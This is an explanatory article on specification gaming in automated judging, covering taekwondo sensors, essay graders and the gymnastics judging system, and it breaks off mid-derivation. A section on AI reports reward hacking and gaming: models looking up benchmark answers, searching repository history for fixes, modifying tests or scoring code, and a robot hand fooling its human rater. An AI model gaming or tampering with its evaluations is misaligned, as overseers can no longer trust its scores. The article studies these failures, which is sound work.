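# Specification gaming in automated judging: when a machine's scoring rule departs from what the judges meant

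## What specification gaming in automated judging is

Olympic taekwondo uses electronic sensors in fighters' socks and body armour to award points, which come mostly from kicks. Moenig (2017), in *Dominant features and negative trends in the current World Taekwondo Federation (WTF)*, describes how a light touch with the foot can earn as much as a powerful kick, because the sensors register only contact above a set level.

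Specification gaming means raising a score by satisfying the rule a judge applies without doing what the people behind the rule wanted. It can happen under human judges too, but it is a particular hazard when the judge is automated, meaning that a device or program turns a performance or an answer into a score. An automated judge cannot set its rule aside when a performance plainly fails to do what was wanted. Examples of automated judges include the sensors in taekwondo, motion-capture systems that measure a gymnast's joints, programs that grade essays, test suites that check computer code, and language models that mark answers.

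### From a purpose to a score

The intended criterion is what the people who set a contest or an exam want to reward, whether or not anyone has written it down. The machine applies an encoded rule, made up of measured quantities, cut-offs, weights and a way of combining them. Translating the criterion into the rule takes several steps, and part of the criterion can be lost at each.

Putting the criterion into words is already hard. Juan Moreno, an Olympic medallist and coach, told Asia Times' *Has technology destroyed taekwondo* (2019) that when the International Olympic Committee asked at a meeting what a point was, the taekwondo side could only answer "trembling shock", the sport's traditional phrase for a blow that jolts the opponent. Referees had presumably been looking for more, since a kick used to score when it was strong, accurate and properly executed, according to PATU (2022), the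 Pan American Taekwondo Union. The answer therefore left out accuracy and execution before any engineer had built anything.

A sensor cannot measure how well a kick is executed, so its designers need a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. In taekwondo the proxy is contact between the foot sensor and the protector, which many bad kicks produce as well as good ones. Automated essay graders also use proxies, on a larger scale. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) list the features that the program e-rater uses, including grammar errors, sentence variety and sophistication of vocabulary. E-rater belongs to Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American testing organisation where two of the three work. The three researchers acknowledge that such features only approximate what human raters consider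 when they apply a rubric, the written list of criteria for each mark.

The threshold is a cut-off at which the score jumps. If *x* is the measured impact and *τ* the threshold, the body protector awards *w* points when *x* ≥ *τ* and nothing when *x* < *τ*. The amount by which *x* exceeds *τ* makes no difference, so a tap that just clears the threshold scores the same as a kick that knocks the opponent back. Officials adjust the threshold by weight division, age group and sex. Setting it too low causes false passes, in which kicks that don't deserve credit score, and setting it too high causes false fails, in which kicks that deserve credit don't.

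The remaining part of the rule above is the choice of weights, *w*. In 2016 the sensors stayed the same, but the federation's rules gave two points for a kick to the trunk and still only one for a punch. Moenig objected that this would shrink the advantage of high kicks and make punching even less worthwhile. E-rater gets its weights from a linear regression and adds up the weighted features, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. In principle, an essay can use rare words to offset the points it loses for making little sense, and someone has written a program that exploits this by generating grammatical nonsense.

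### Mismatch, gaming and tampering

People often run together three different failures, and the remedies for them differ.

A mismatch is any case in which the encoded rule and the intended criterion give different verdicts, whether or not anyone exploits it. Moenig notes that even accidental contact between a foot and an opponent's head could bring points, and a fighter who scores that way has not gamed anything. The intended criterion for head kicks had itself changed, however. Fox Sports' *Taekwondo changes rules to make sport safer* (2012) reported that officials had deliberately dropped the impact requirement for the head, to protect fighters and to encourage head kicks without extreme force. By then, officials wanted a deliberate light kick to the head to score. Points for an accidental brush were still a mismatch, and so were points for a light touch to the trunk, where officials had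 announced no such change.

Specification gaming begins when those being judged aim for a mismatch between the scoring rule and what the judges meant. Taekwondo fighters do this with the fencing kick, raising the front foot and pushing the sole against the opponent's protector. PATU says that this kick rarely earned points from referees but scores efficiently with sensors, and that it also blocks the opponent's attack. *AI-Driven Real-Time Kick Classification in Olympic Taekwondo Using Sensor Fusion* (2025) still partly blames the sensors and the scoring rules for this style.

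Whether the fencing kick counts as gaming depends on who states the criterion. Jay Park, a Canadian coach, conceded to Asia Times that taekwondo had become more about winning than about looking good. But he denied that the electronics had wrecked the sport, and pointed out that the new techniques had let countries without a taekwondo tradition win. In his view, a push kick that scores may simply be good tactics. After the Tokyo Olympics, however, the federation's own rules committee proposed sensors that could tell the sole of the foot from the instep, so that push kicks would earn less. At least some of the people responsible for the rule therefore thought it was rewarding the wrong thing.

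Tampering is an attack on the scoring machinery. Olympedia, a reference site on Olympic history, recounts that when the Soviet pentathlete Boris Onishchenko fenced at the 1976 Montreal Olympics, his sword registered a hit against a British opponent though he did not seem to have come close. The same thing happened in his next bout, and the British asked for an inspection. NZPA's *Russian out for cheating*, a news agency report of the time, says that officials found the weapon wired to score without touching anyone. The rule "a touch scores" was sound, but its input was false, so the remedy was to inspect the weapon, and rewording the rule would not have helped. Inspection does not stop the fencing kick, because this push kick scores even when every sock and protector is in order.

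### The same idea in AI, testing and economics

The term specification gaming comes from AI research. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, an article from the laboratory DeepMind, defined it as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected about 60 examples by then. The best known is a boat race in the computer game Coast Runners, which Amodei and Clark had described in 2016. The designers wanted the agent, a program that learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, to finish the race as fast as possible. To help it learn this, they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks on the course. The agent learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

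The learning algorithm worked correctly here, because circling was the better policy under the rewards the designers had chosen. Krakovna and colleagues add that intermediate rewards can change the best policy unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that the reward for each step equals the change in some measure of progress. Such rewards add up to zero over a loop back to the starting point, but the green blocks gave a reward on every lap.

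AI researchers also use the term "reward hacking" for specification gaming by an AI system whose training or evaluation depends on the score. Writers use these terms loosely. Krakovna and colleagues list reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the reward signal itself, among the challenges of specification gaming, and others call all of it cheating.

Gaming does not require an intention to cheat, according to a late 2025 page on AI models that cheat in evaluations by NIST, the American standards institute. What matters for the validity of a measurement is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. This seems right for anyone who has to rely on a score, although a sports tribunal deciding on a penalty would also ask about the competitor's intention. NIST's test depends entirely on knowing what the evaluator intended. Krakovna and colleagues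 describe a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. They place this trick on the same spectrum of surprising solutions as a brilliant, unforeseen move by the Go program AlphaGo, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the good solutions from the bad.

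Educational testing has its own version of this concept. Test designers call the ability they want to measure the construct. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) defines construct-irrelevant factors as features of a response that are unrelated to the construct. A test taker who deliberately supplies such features is using a construct-irrelevant response strategy, a term from the title of *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)* (Bejar, Flor and colleagues, 2014). One current example is the memorised template, an all-purpose essay with blanks for the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025), a study from the testing company Pearson, reproduces a template that opens by deploring a conspicuous trend of today's world,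 with a blank for the trend.

What counts as irrelevant depends on what the test is meant to measure. Spelling is relevant in a test of written English. Walsh and Ivan studied a test meant to measure teamwork and judgement, so a grader would be wrong to mark down bad spelling there.

Unlike specification gaming as defined above, the testing term also covers attempts that fail. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) examined "shell language" in essays for the GRE, an American test for graduate admission, and found no evidence that it had affected the scores. When Walsh and Ivan pasted a second copy of each answer below the first, their grader, built on language models, lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82 on a scale of 1 to 5. An earlier system of another type had raised its scores by 0.93 on a scale of 1 to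 6 for the same trick. A proxy that one grader rewards may not raise scores on another, so each grader has to be tested separately.

Economists know the general pattern as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, he wrote that a pattern found in statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, Cahill and colleagues observe that students who write well under time pressure also tend to write more, so essay length is evidence of ability as long as nobody writes for length. Once students learn that longer essays score higher, weak writers pad, and the correlation that justified using length as a proxy weakens. The law is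 an adage, and predicting how fast or how far a measure will decay requires a formal model of the people under pressure.

### Why organisations automate judging

People still hand judging to machines, mostly because human judges have a poor record. Taekwondo's secretary general admitted to match manipulation in 2002, according to Asia Times, and the refereeing at the 2008 Beijing Games drew so many complaints that the sport's Olympic future was in danger, according to AFP's *Taiwan taekwondo fighter disqualified over 'sensor' socks* (2010). The 2009 world championships were the first major tournament to require the sensors. The coaches and officials whom Asia Times met at a 2019 competition all agreed that scoring had become fair, though several of them had ties to the federation. Moenig's testimony is stronger evidence, because he would like the sport to consider abandoning the sensors altogether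 but still grants that they ended the accusations of manipulation and greatly reduced disputes.

Inconsistency is a more common problem in essay marking than corruption. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) lists the known errors of human raters. Some are consistently harsh and others lenient. Some let one good feature influence their judgment of the whole essay (the halo effect), or judge writers by the group they assume they belong to, and many change their standards over time. Cost and speed also matter. In 2012, more than 655,000 people took the GRE and wrote over 1.3 million essays, all of which needed trained readers. A program applies the same criteria to every essay and can return a score almost immediately.

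Zhang worked at ETS, which had an interest in the technology, but her account acknowledges its limits. The programs of 2013 could not directly assess argument or creativity, or check whether a claim was true. They also learned from essays that humans had graded, and could inherit the graders' biases. Human bias affects how one checks any automated judge, because the check compares the machine's verdict with a reference verdict, a careful judgement usually made by experts. If the reference is biased, a machine that agrees with it perfectly will be biased too.

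Human judges can be gamed too. Zhang concedes that padding and fancy vocabulary may sway them, and Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the person rating it believed it had grasped the object. A fair comparison therefore sets the machine's errors, including those gaming will add, against the errors real judges make on the same task for the same money.

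### People and AI systems as the judged party

How much damage a mismatch does depends on the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard, and with how many attempts, the judged party searches for a higher score. For a person, attempts are few and expensive. A fighter has a limited number of bouts, and a candidate pays for every sitting of an exam. People make up for this by learning from one another. After Pearson began to detect templates, Samant and colleagues saw the detection rate fall steadily while influencers and forums passed on the news that the "algorithm had changed". Each update of the detector brought a jump in detections, followed by another decline over the following months. (Pearson withheld the actual percentages, so the size of the swings is unknown.)

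An AI system in training may make thousands of attempts, so it can find a loophole by chance without learning of it from a forum. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of turning up a loophole, the probability of finding it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999^*n*. That is about 0.3% for a candidate who sits an exam three times and more than 99.99% for a system that makes 10,000 attempts. A student who finds a trick may also think it dishonest or fear disqualification. In reinforcement learning, which was used to train the boat, a high reward makes the behaviour that earned it more likely next time, unless the designers have included a penalty in the reward or trained the system by other means to avoid such tricks.

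AI systems also have more ways to affect their scores. NIST reports that models under evaluation can often run code and search the internet, and that evaluators have caught some looking up the answers to benchmark questions online. Others searched a software project's history for the later fix to the bug they had to repair. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, saw models modify the tests or the scoring code, which is the same kind of tampering as Onishchenko's sword.

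Krakovna and colleagues argue that a slight error in a specification may do no harm until the learning algorithm is good enough to find the intricate solution that exploits it. On this argument, a scoring rule that nobody has changed can fail simply because a stronger system takes the test. Some later evidence is consistent with this. NIST cites researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic who built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and the more capable models generally cheated more often.

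## Turning a judge's criterion into a measurement: the case of gymnastics

A machine that helps judge gymnastics has to identify which of several hundred named skills an athlete has just performed, whereas a taekwondo sensor only has to register contact above a set level. This requires definitions a computer can apply, but the sport's existing rulebook, the Code of Points, was written for people watching with the naked eye. Since 2017, World Gymnastics, the governing body long known by its French initials FIG, has been working with the Japanese company Fujitsu to turn that rulebook into measurements.

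### Difficulty and execution

A gymnastics score has two main parts. The difficulty score rewards what the athlete did, and since 2006 it has had no upper limit, so harder routines can always earn more. The execution score starts at 10 and falls with each fault in how the athlete did it. *Computerised Gymnastics Judging Scoring System Implementation* (Allen, Fenton and Parry) describes a typical panel of two difficulty judges and five execution judges.

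The Filipino gymnast Carlos Yulo's floor routine at the October 2026 World Championships in Rotterdam shows how the parts of a score combine. According to SunStar, a Philippine newspaper, he received 5.800 for difficulty, 7.633 for execution and 0.10 for a steady landing, less a 0.30 penalty, for a total of 13.233.

On most apparatus, judges build the difficulty score from individual skills, called elements. Each element has a letter that sets its value, with A worth 0.1, B worth 0.2 and so on. A vault is a single element with its own value. FIG's *Women's Artistic Gymnastics* tables for 2025 to 2028 list a handspring followed by a piked forward somersault at 3.80, or 4.00 with a half twist and 4.40 with a full twist.

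A somersault's value depends on body shape as well as twist. A gymnast can somersault in a tuck, with hips and knees bent; in a pike, with hips bent and legs straight; or in a stretched position, called a layout. The stretched version usually earns more because a long body is harder to turn over than a folded one.

Execution judges can deduct a little for a slight bend at the hips and more for a deep one, but difficulty judges have to choose a category, and the tables contain no value for a vault that is three-quarters of a layout.

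### From camera images to a named skill

Early versions of Fujitsu's Judging Support System (JSS) used the laser sensors that guide self-driving cars, but the current one works from video, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI is changing gymnastics judging*. Exame's *Ginástica pode ter notas avaliadas por IA em Los Angeles 2028* (2026) reports that most apparatus have four cameras and the floor can have eight. Combining several views locates a point on the body in three dimensions, unless something, such as a coach, blocks the cameras.

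A deep-learning model, a program trained on many examples instead of given hand-written instructions, then finds the gymnast's joints in the images and gives each one coordinates. The system uses these coordinates to calculate quantities such as the arch of the trunk, the angles of the hip and knee, the width of a split and the body's position relative to the apparatus (OA Sport, *Tecnologia, intelligenza artificiale e JSS*, 2026).

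The geometry of an angle is simple once the joints have coordinates. If *S*, *H* and *K* are the positions of the shoulder, hip and knee, the hip angle *θ* satisfies

cos *θ* = (*S* − *H*) · (*K* − *H*) / (|*S* − *H*| |*K* − *H*|),

and a perfectly straight body gives 180 degrees. The result can only be as good as the coordinates. If the hip and knee are 40 cm apart and the model places the knee 1.4 cm too far forward, the angle changes by about 2 degrees.

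The last stage uses rules instead of machine learning. World Gymnastics' *AI Description* explains that programmers have written the structure of the elements and the criteria of the Code of Points into the system. The system breaks a sequence of movement into common motions and recognises each element as a particular combination of them.

A wrong verdict can therefore come from either stage. The learned stage may locate a hip incorrectly, and better cameras or more training data can reduce such errors. The programmed stage may apply a badly chosen boundary to accurate coordinates, which only a change to the rule will fix.

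Fujitsu told MIT Technology Review that its system could recognise about 2,000 elements and agreed with a human identifying the same element about 90% of the time. As a measure of accuracy, this figure counts every disagreement as the machine's error, although the human may have been wrong. It also averages over easy and hard cases. Judges want help with the close ones, such as a vault halfway between a pike and a layout, and agreement on those is probably much lower than on vaults that nobody could mistake.

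Within seconds after a routine ends, judges can see it from several angles, along with the measurements. The system does not assess artistry, and in 2023 officials did not think it was ready yet to assess connections between skills on the beam or dance elements on the floor. Execution judges still decide their own deductions.

The system's role has grown since the 2019 championships in Stuttgart, where judges had its multi-angle view on the pommel horse, the rings and both vaults, according to Fujitsu's *Judging Support System Co-development with FIG*. By 2023 it covered every apparatus, but only for inquiries, in which an athlete challenges the difficulty score, and for "blocked scores", in which a judge and a supervisor disagree significantly. Kommersant's *По телам их узнаете их* nevertheless describes Rotterdam as the first championships at which judges had the analysis on all ten apparatus.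 The most likely explanation is that access widened, since a coach quoted by EssentiallySports was pleased that the difficulty panel could now use the system. But the federation's website still lists inquiries and blocked scores as its uses, so it is uncertain how routinely the difficulty judges consulted it.

### Putting a body position into numbers

World Gymnastics' *Element Recognition Criteria* is a public guide to how judges recognise difficulty, with angles and distances measured by JSS. A working group of six produced it, and the heads of the women's and men's technical committees approved it. People therefore set the boundaries and use JSS to see where a performance falls.

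During 2025, judges were evidently unsure when to credit a dismount from the uneven bars as a double stretched backward somersault. In FIG's *Newsletter N° 01* (2026), the women's committee explained that the gymnast must stay stretched "for the majority of the salto" between the moment her body is horizontal, with her stomach towards the floor, and the moment she is upside down, which judges should identify by her legs being vertical. If she does, the dismount is a D, worth 0.4; otherwise it is a double piked somersault, a C worth 0.3.

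A tenth of a point can decide a medal. At the 2024 Paris Olympics, the American gymnast Jordan Chiles gained a tenth from an inquiry about one element of her floor routine, which moved her into the bronze position until Romania objected that the inquiry had come four seconds late.

The committee's wording specifies which period to examine and which body part marks its end. It gives no hip angle for "stretched", so a programmer would have to get one from elsewhere. "Majority" could mean most of the time or most of the rotation. Because a body spins faster when it folds, a gymnast who stays stretched for the first half of the rotation and pikes for the second spends more than half the time stretched. She passes if the program counts time but not if it counts degrees. Someone watching by eye would hardly notice the difference, but a program has to use one measure or the other.

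Other rules specify numbers. For gymnasts aged 12 and 13, a circling skill close to the bar must finish within 30 degrees of a handstand to count towards a required part of the routine, according to the same newsletter. The angle also affects the difficulty value and the deductions, which follow the ordinary Code. An error in measuring the angle can therefore affect the score in three ways.

In a split leap to ring position, the Code requires 180 degrees between the legs, the rear foot at head height, an arched body and the head dropped back. The first two requirements are easy to express as coordinates. For "arched", someone must also decide how much bend is enough and where in the spine to measure it. Fujitsu's developers faced the same difficulty with stillness, and had to teach the system how little movement counts as "stopping".

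The published criteria give all the angles, but they are deliberately incomplete. World Gymnastics warns that other execution factors could determine whether an element gets its difficulty value, so a coach who trains an athlete to the published angle cannot be certain that the element will be credited.

### The downgraded vaults in Rotterdam

In Rotterdam, the distinction between piked and stretched positions became a public dispute. Ellie Black of Canada vaulted a handspring followed by a stretched forward somersault with a full twist. The judges credited it as piked in both qualification and the October 24 final, which lowered her score by 0.6 points each time, according to EssentiallySports. The piked version is worth 4.40, so the stretched one would have been worth 5.00.

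Black finished fifth with 13.966. The medallists scored 14.466, 14.233 and 14.166, according to Nemzeti Sport's *Torna-vb* (2026). A vault final averages two vaults, so 0.6 on one vault changes the result by 0.3. With full difficulty and everything else unchanged, Black would have scored 14.266 and won silver.

EssentiallySports warns that the results do not establish that the downgrade alone cost her a medal. This caution is reasonable because judges who accepted the vault as a layout might have deducted more for the bent hips. An extra execution deduction of 0.1 would have left her with 14.216 and bronze, and an extra 0.3 would have left her with 14.116 and no medal.

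Two men lost difficulty points on another vault, the piked Dragulescu, a handspring into a double forward somersault with a half turn. Bermudez, who collected the athletes' comments from other outlets, reports in *AI-Assisted Gymnastics Judging Could Be Coming to LA 2028 Olympics* that the judges credited Yulo with 5.2 instead of 5.6. "I'm not a robot," Yulo complained, adding that everyone felt the position was a pike. Harry Hepworth of Britain also lost four tenths. He said that he bends his legs on the half twist to prepare for a safe landing, and that the detection system "said I was doing a tuck position".

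Hepworth came sixth and Yulo seventh. SunStar confirms Yulo's placing and gives his score as 13.833, but it lists a difficulty of 5.600, which seems to contradict the downgrade. It also lists 8.033 for execution and a penalty of 0.30. These figures add up to 13.333, not 13.833, so they may describe just one of his two vaults. The bronze medallist scored 14.366, according to Nemzeti Sport, more than half a point above Yulo. Restoring the 0.4 would have added only 0.2 to Yulo's average, so the downgrade did not keep him off the podium. Hepworth believed the downgrade had dropped him a few places.

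All three athletes connected their downgrades with the technology, but their accounts are not evidence of what the system did. World Gymnastics states that JSS makes no official judging decisions, and Kommersant also reports that people made the decisions in Rotterdam. The judges may have followed the system's measurements, or looked at them and reached the same view on their own. None of the press accounts gives the measured angle or the boundary that the athlete missed. In Black's case, the commentator at Balance Beam Situation, a gymnastics website, independently noted a slight hip angle throughout her vault. The bend was therefore visible to a person, and the remaining dispute was over whether it made the vault a pike.

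Black had watched her vaults from the Paris Olympics, which counted as layouts, and thought that her vaults in Rotterdam were better. The Paris judges didn't have JSS, since the federation's president, Morinari Watanabe, had tried and failed to get it into those Games. But Black also said that judges had slightly changed how they treat layouts under the new Code. Because the stricter reading and JSS were introduced in the same period, her comparison doesn't show which of them caused her to lose the 0.6. A federation could find out by having judges rescore the Paris recordings under the new Code, once with the measurements and once without.

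### Should a bent hip cost difficulty?

Black called the practice "a little bit backwards" and said "it should be a layout and you should be taking a deduction for form". On this argument, a gymnast who attempts a stretched somersault and bends slightly has performed a difficult skill imperfectly, and the execution score should account for the imperfection.

The rules partly support her. British Gymnastics' *Vault help sheet* (2024), based on the current Code, lists as execution faults both poor body alignment in a stretched somersault and piking too early instead of holding the stretched position. So judges could already deduct for her fault without changing the name of the vault. Renaming it may even penalize her twice, because the same sheet has a deduction for inexact pike positions, and a body bent only slightly at the hips makes a very shallow pike.

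However, the rules still need a boundary between a pike and a layout. If form never affected difficulty, a gymnast could perform an obvious pike, call it a layout and keep the extra 0.6. She would gain whenever the execution judges deducted less than 0.6 for it, which would be unfair to anyone who performed the piked vault well and claimed only its proper value. Black did not argue that form should never affect difficulty. She also said, "I don't think that's a pike," which is a claim about where the boundary belongs. That objection would still apply even if everyone agreed that a real pike should lose the extra 0.6.

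World Gymnastics' first argument for measurement is that no judge can be expected to match the system on close calls involving small angles. The law firm Marks & Clerk's *AI-assisted Judging Potentially To Make Its Olympic Debut In 2028* (2026) gives the example of skills on the rings that require a particular angle, such as 45 degrees, which the eye cannot tell from 44 or 46. Steve Butcher, a senior figure at the federation, told MIT Technology Review that judges face many "50/50 decisions" in a competition. If judges are guessing, two athletes with identical positions can get different scores.

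Judges also get tired. One interviewed by Allen and colleagues thought it was too much to ask for the same accuracy fourteen hours into a day. The system applies the same standard in the morning and late at night. Black's complaint that judges did not score positions the same way across different vaults would, if true, weaken the claim of consistency, but so far her word is the only evidence for it.

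The federation is surely right that a camera system can measure a hip angle better than a person sitting beside the mat, but this does not show that the limit on bending is in the right place. When people judged by eye, small bends passed because nobody could see them, so the rule was more lenient in practice than on paper. Exact measurement removes that leniency, even though nobody voted to remove it.

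### What a cut-off does to close calls

Better measurement reduces mistakes at a boundary, but some always remain, and the size of the step determines how much they cost. An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose that a vault loses 0.4 points of difficulty if the hips bend past a certain angle. A gymnast's true position is *d* degrees on the good side of the boundary, and the measurement has a random error that follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of *σ* degrees. The system downgrades her wrongly when the error exceeds *d* in the bad direction, which has the probability

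*P* = Φ(−*d*/*σ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Her expected loss is 0.4 × *P*.

With *σ* = 2 and *d* = 1, the probability is Φ(−0.5), or about 31%. When this happens she loses the whole 0.4 points, and otherwise she gets the score she deserves, so her average loss is 0.12 points. At 5 degrees from the boundary, the probability falls to 0.6%.

For comparison, suppose that a judge working by eye makes errors with a standard deviation of 6 degrees (also an invented figure).

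| True position | Wrongly downgraded, error of 2° | Expected loss | Wrongly downgraded, error of 6° | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° inside | 31% | 0.12 | 43% | 0.17 |
| 3° inside | 7% | 0.03 | 31% | 0.12 |
| 5° inside | 0.6% | 0.002 | 20% | 0.08 |

On these numbers, the machine is better at every angle, but its advantage is modest right beside the boundary and very large a few degrees away. Gymnasts whose position is clearly good benefit most. For those right at the boundary, the result is still close to random, but it now looks more authoritative because it was measured.

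The example assumes that errors are as likely to help the gymnast as to hurt her. A system that read every hip as 1 degree too bent would put her exactly on the boundary and downgrade her half the time. Averaging several readings reduces random error, so four independent readings would halve the standard deviation and lower her chance of a downgrade from 31% to about 16%. Averaging would not reduce a constant bias, because all four readings would share it.

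A graded deduction spreads the same 0.4 over a range of angles, so the score doesn't jump at any one angle. If the deduction begins 5 degrees inside the old boundary and grows by 0.04 per degree, it reaches 0.4 at 5 degrees outside. The gymnast who is 1 degree inside the old boundary should now lose 0.16. A measurement error of 2 degrees changes her score by only 0.08, and the average error in her deduction is about 0.06.

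A sloped deduction also penalizes athletes who were safe under the step. A gymnast 5 degrees inside the line deserves no deduction, but about half the time the system will read her as slightly worse than she is. Her expected loss rises from 0.002 under the step to about 0.03 under the slope. The slope therefore replaces rare, large mistakes for a few athletes near the line with frequent, small ones for many. A tenth can decide a medal, so small mistakes matter too, although they are easier to bear than a sudden 0.4 deduction.

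### Whether measurement can be too exact

Willem Standaert, an associate professor at the University of Liège's business school, has studied AI-assisted judging in gymnastics with colleagues. He described the study in an article for allAfrica before the 2026 Winter Olympics. It involved judges, gymnasts, coaches, federations, technology providers and fans, and the article reports tensions between things these groups want. These findings help identify what could go wrong, but the article gives no figures on how often the system errs, so it provides little evidence of how much has gone wrong.

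Where a human judge sees a straight leg, the system may report an angle of 179 degrees. According to Standaert, this can hold athletes to a precision that bodies can't realistically achieve and punish faults that nobody could see. The danger is real, but it comes from a rule that requires 180 degrees with no tolerance, not from the measurement itself. Human judges allowed for such small deviations without a written tolerance, but a program needs one to be specified.

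Standaert also warns of new biases. A system trained mainly on men's performances or on a dominant style might penalise some body types without its developers intending it. Standaert gives this as an illustration and does not claim to have found it in JSS. To test for such a bias in a system built like JSS, researchers would check whether the learned stage makes larger joint errors for some athletes than for others.

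Consistent scoring also needs continuous human work, because the sport keeps changing. FIG's newsletter lists six new women's elements from 2025 alone. Two of them are the same release and catch on the uneven bars with a full turn, rated F for difficulty when piked and G when stretched. Each new element needs its own recognition rule, and this pair needs another boundary between the piked and stretched body shapes.

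Standaert's study and the earlier interviews agree most clearly about artistic expression. He reports that AI struggles with it, and most of the nine people Allen and colleagues interviewed believed that the system could not judge it. Those nine were judges, coaches, gymnasts and media people, too few to represent the sport. They also worried about which version of a skill the system would use for comparison, a concern that fits the Rotterdam disputes well. Most did not expect the technology to change training, but Black, after her downgrades, said she might work on a different vault.

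### The choices a rule-maker has to make

Turning a position into a rule requires choosing a quantity to measure. For "stretched", the angle between shoulder, hip and knee isolates the bend at the hips. If the ankle were used instead of the knee, the angle would also change when the knees bend, so a gymnast with straight hips and slightly bent knees would seem to be piking. Hepworth's explanation shows that the choice affects safety as well as accuracy. If he bends his legs to land safely, a rule that measures knee angle at that point of the vault deducts 0.4.

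When a rule measures therefore matters as much as what it measures. It could use the angle at one instant, take an average, require a majority as FIG does for the bars dismount, or require the position in every frame. The last option sounds the fairest but is the most sensitive to measurement error. For the gymnast who is 5 degrees inside the boundary, each reading has a 0.6% chance of being wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 frames is misread is 1 − 0.9938^50, or about 27%. The real figure would be lower because errors in neighbouring frames are usually similar, but a rule that requires a majority of frames hardly has this problem.

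Suppose the federation adds a tolerance, moving the boundary outwards by 2 degrees to give athletes the benefit of the doubt. A gymnast who is 1 degree inside the original line now has a 7% chance of a false fail instead of 31%. But one who is 1 degree outside it now wrongly gets credit 69% of the time, up from 31%. Changing the tolerance reduces one error only by increasing the other, so somebody has to decide which is worse. Reducing both requires a more accurate instrument. The instrument's makers should publish its error in degrees, because rule-makers cannot set a sensible tolerance without knowing it.

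The remaining decision is between a step and a slope, and a federation may reasonably want both. It can keep a step for positions that everyone would call a pike and use a graded deduction for the bent layouts before that point, which is close to what Black asked for. She did not mention that this would limit appeals. As Allen and colleagues point out, gymnasts can appeal their difficulty score but not their execution score. If her bent hips had lowered her execution score instead, she would probably have lost fewer points, but she could not have challenged the deduction.

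## Predicting how competitors will respond to a scoring rule

After losing difficulty points in Rotterdam, Ellie Black said she might work on a different vault. Competitors adapt like this whenever a rule changes. Old recordings show only how well a proxy tracked quality among people who were not yet aiming at it, so a designer who tests a rule on them also has to predict, before approving it, what people will do once they know what earns points.

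### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law does not explain why a measure should fail once it becomes a target, but *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from noise. If a score is true quality plus a random error, the highest scorers tend to be both good and lucky. Suppose that gymnasts' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.4 points and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.2. If both follow a bell curve, the share of a score difference that reflects quality is 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.2²), or 80%. A gymnast who scores a full point above average is then, on average, only 0.8 better. This happens even when nobody tries to game the score, and Manheim and Garrabrant stress that it affects every inexact measure. But the damage is mild, because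 the same 80% applies to everyone and the top scorer still has the highest expected quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the effect with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and suggests that ordinary probability theory can correct for it.

This reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same model of quality plus error and finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. If huge errors are common enough, however, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scores. For example, if a body protector occasionally recorded an enormous impact for no reason, those false readings would top any list of the hardest kicks.

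Extremal failure happens when people push the proxy outside the range in which anyone had observed it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of an automated judge that learns from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. They had seen something like this in other experiments, where AI systems trained against such judges produced very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

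Causal failure comes from the organisers' own intervention. Students who read widely tend to know rare words and also to argue well, so vocabulary is a fair sign of good writing. If an exam board sends every school a list of 500 rare words to learn, vocabulary scores will rise, but the students won't have read more or become better at arguing. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skills before two tests whose results used to be correlated. The correlation is then likely to be weaker, because the teacher has changed one of its causes.

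Adversarial failure comes from people with their own goals. Referees rarely awarded points for the fencing kick in taekwondo, so designers could learn little from matches judged by eye about what would happen when sensors rewarded it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this type of failure a cobra effect, after the (possibly untrue) story that officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Competitors can also exploit a judge's errors without anyone performing differently. If a camera system read some body types as straighter than they were, a national team could select gymnasts with those bodies.

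A designer can use old recordings to estimate the noise, and so the regressional effect. But the recordings contain no performances outside the old range and none by people who knew the new rule, so predicting the other failures requires some model of what competitors want and can do.

### A contestant with ten units of effort

An invented example shows how much a contestant's response can cost. An essay writer has 10 units of effort to divide between substance, *x*, and surface polish, *y*. Quality depends only on substance and equals √*x*, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. The automated judge awards

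*S* = 2√*x* + *b*√*y*,

where *b* is the weight on surface polish. The writer wants the highest score.

Moving a little effort from substance to surface pays as long as surface earns more at the margin. The marginal return is 1/√*x* on substance and *b*/(2√*y*) on surface. At the best split the two are equal, which gives √*y*/√*x* = *b*/2, and so

*y*/*x* = *b*²/4 and *x* = 40/(4 + *b*²).

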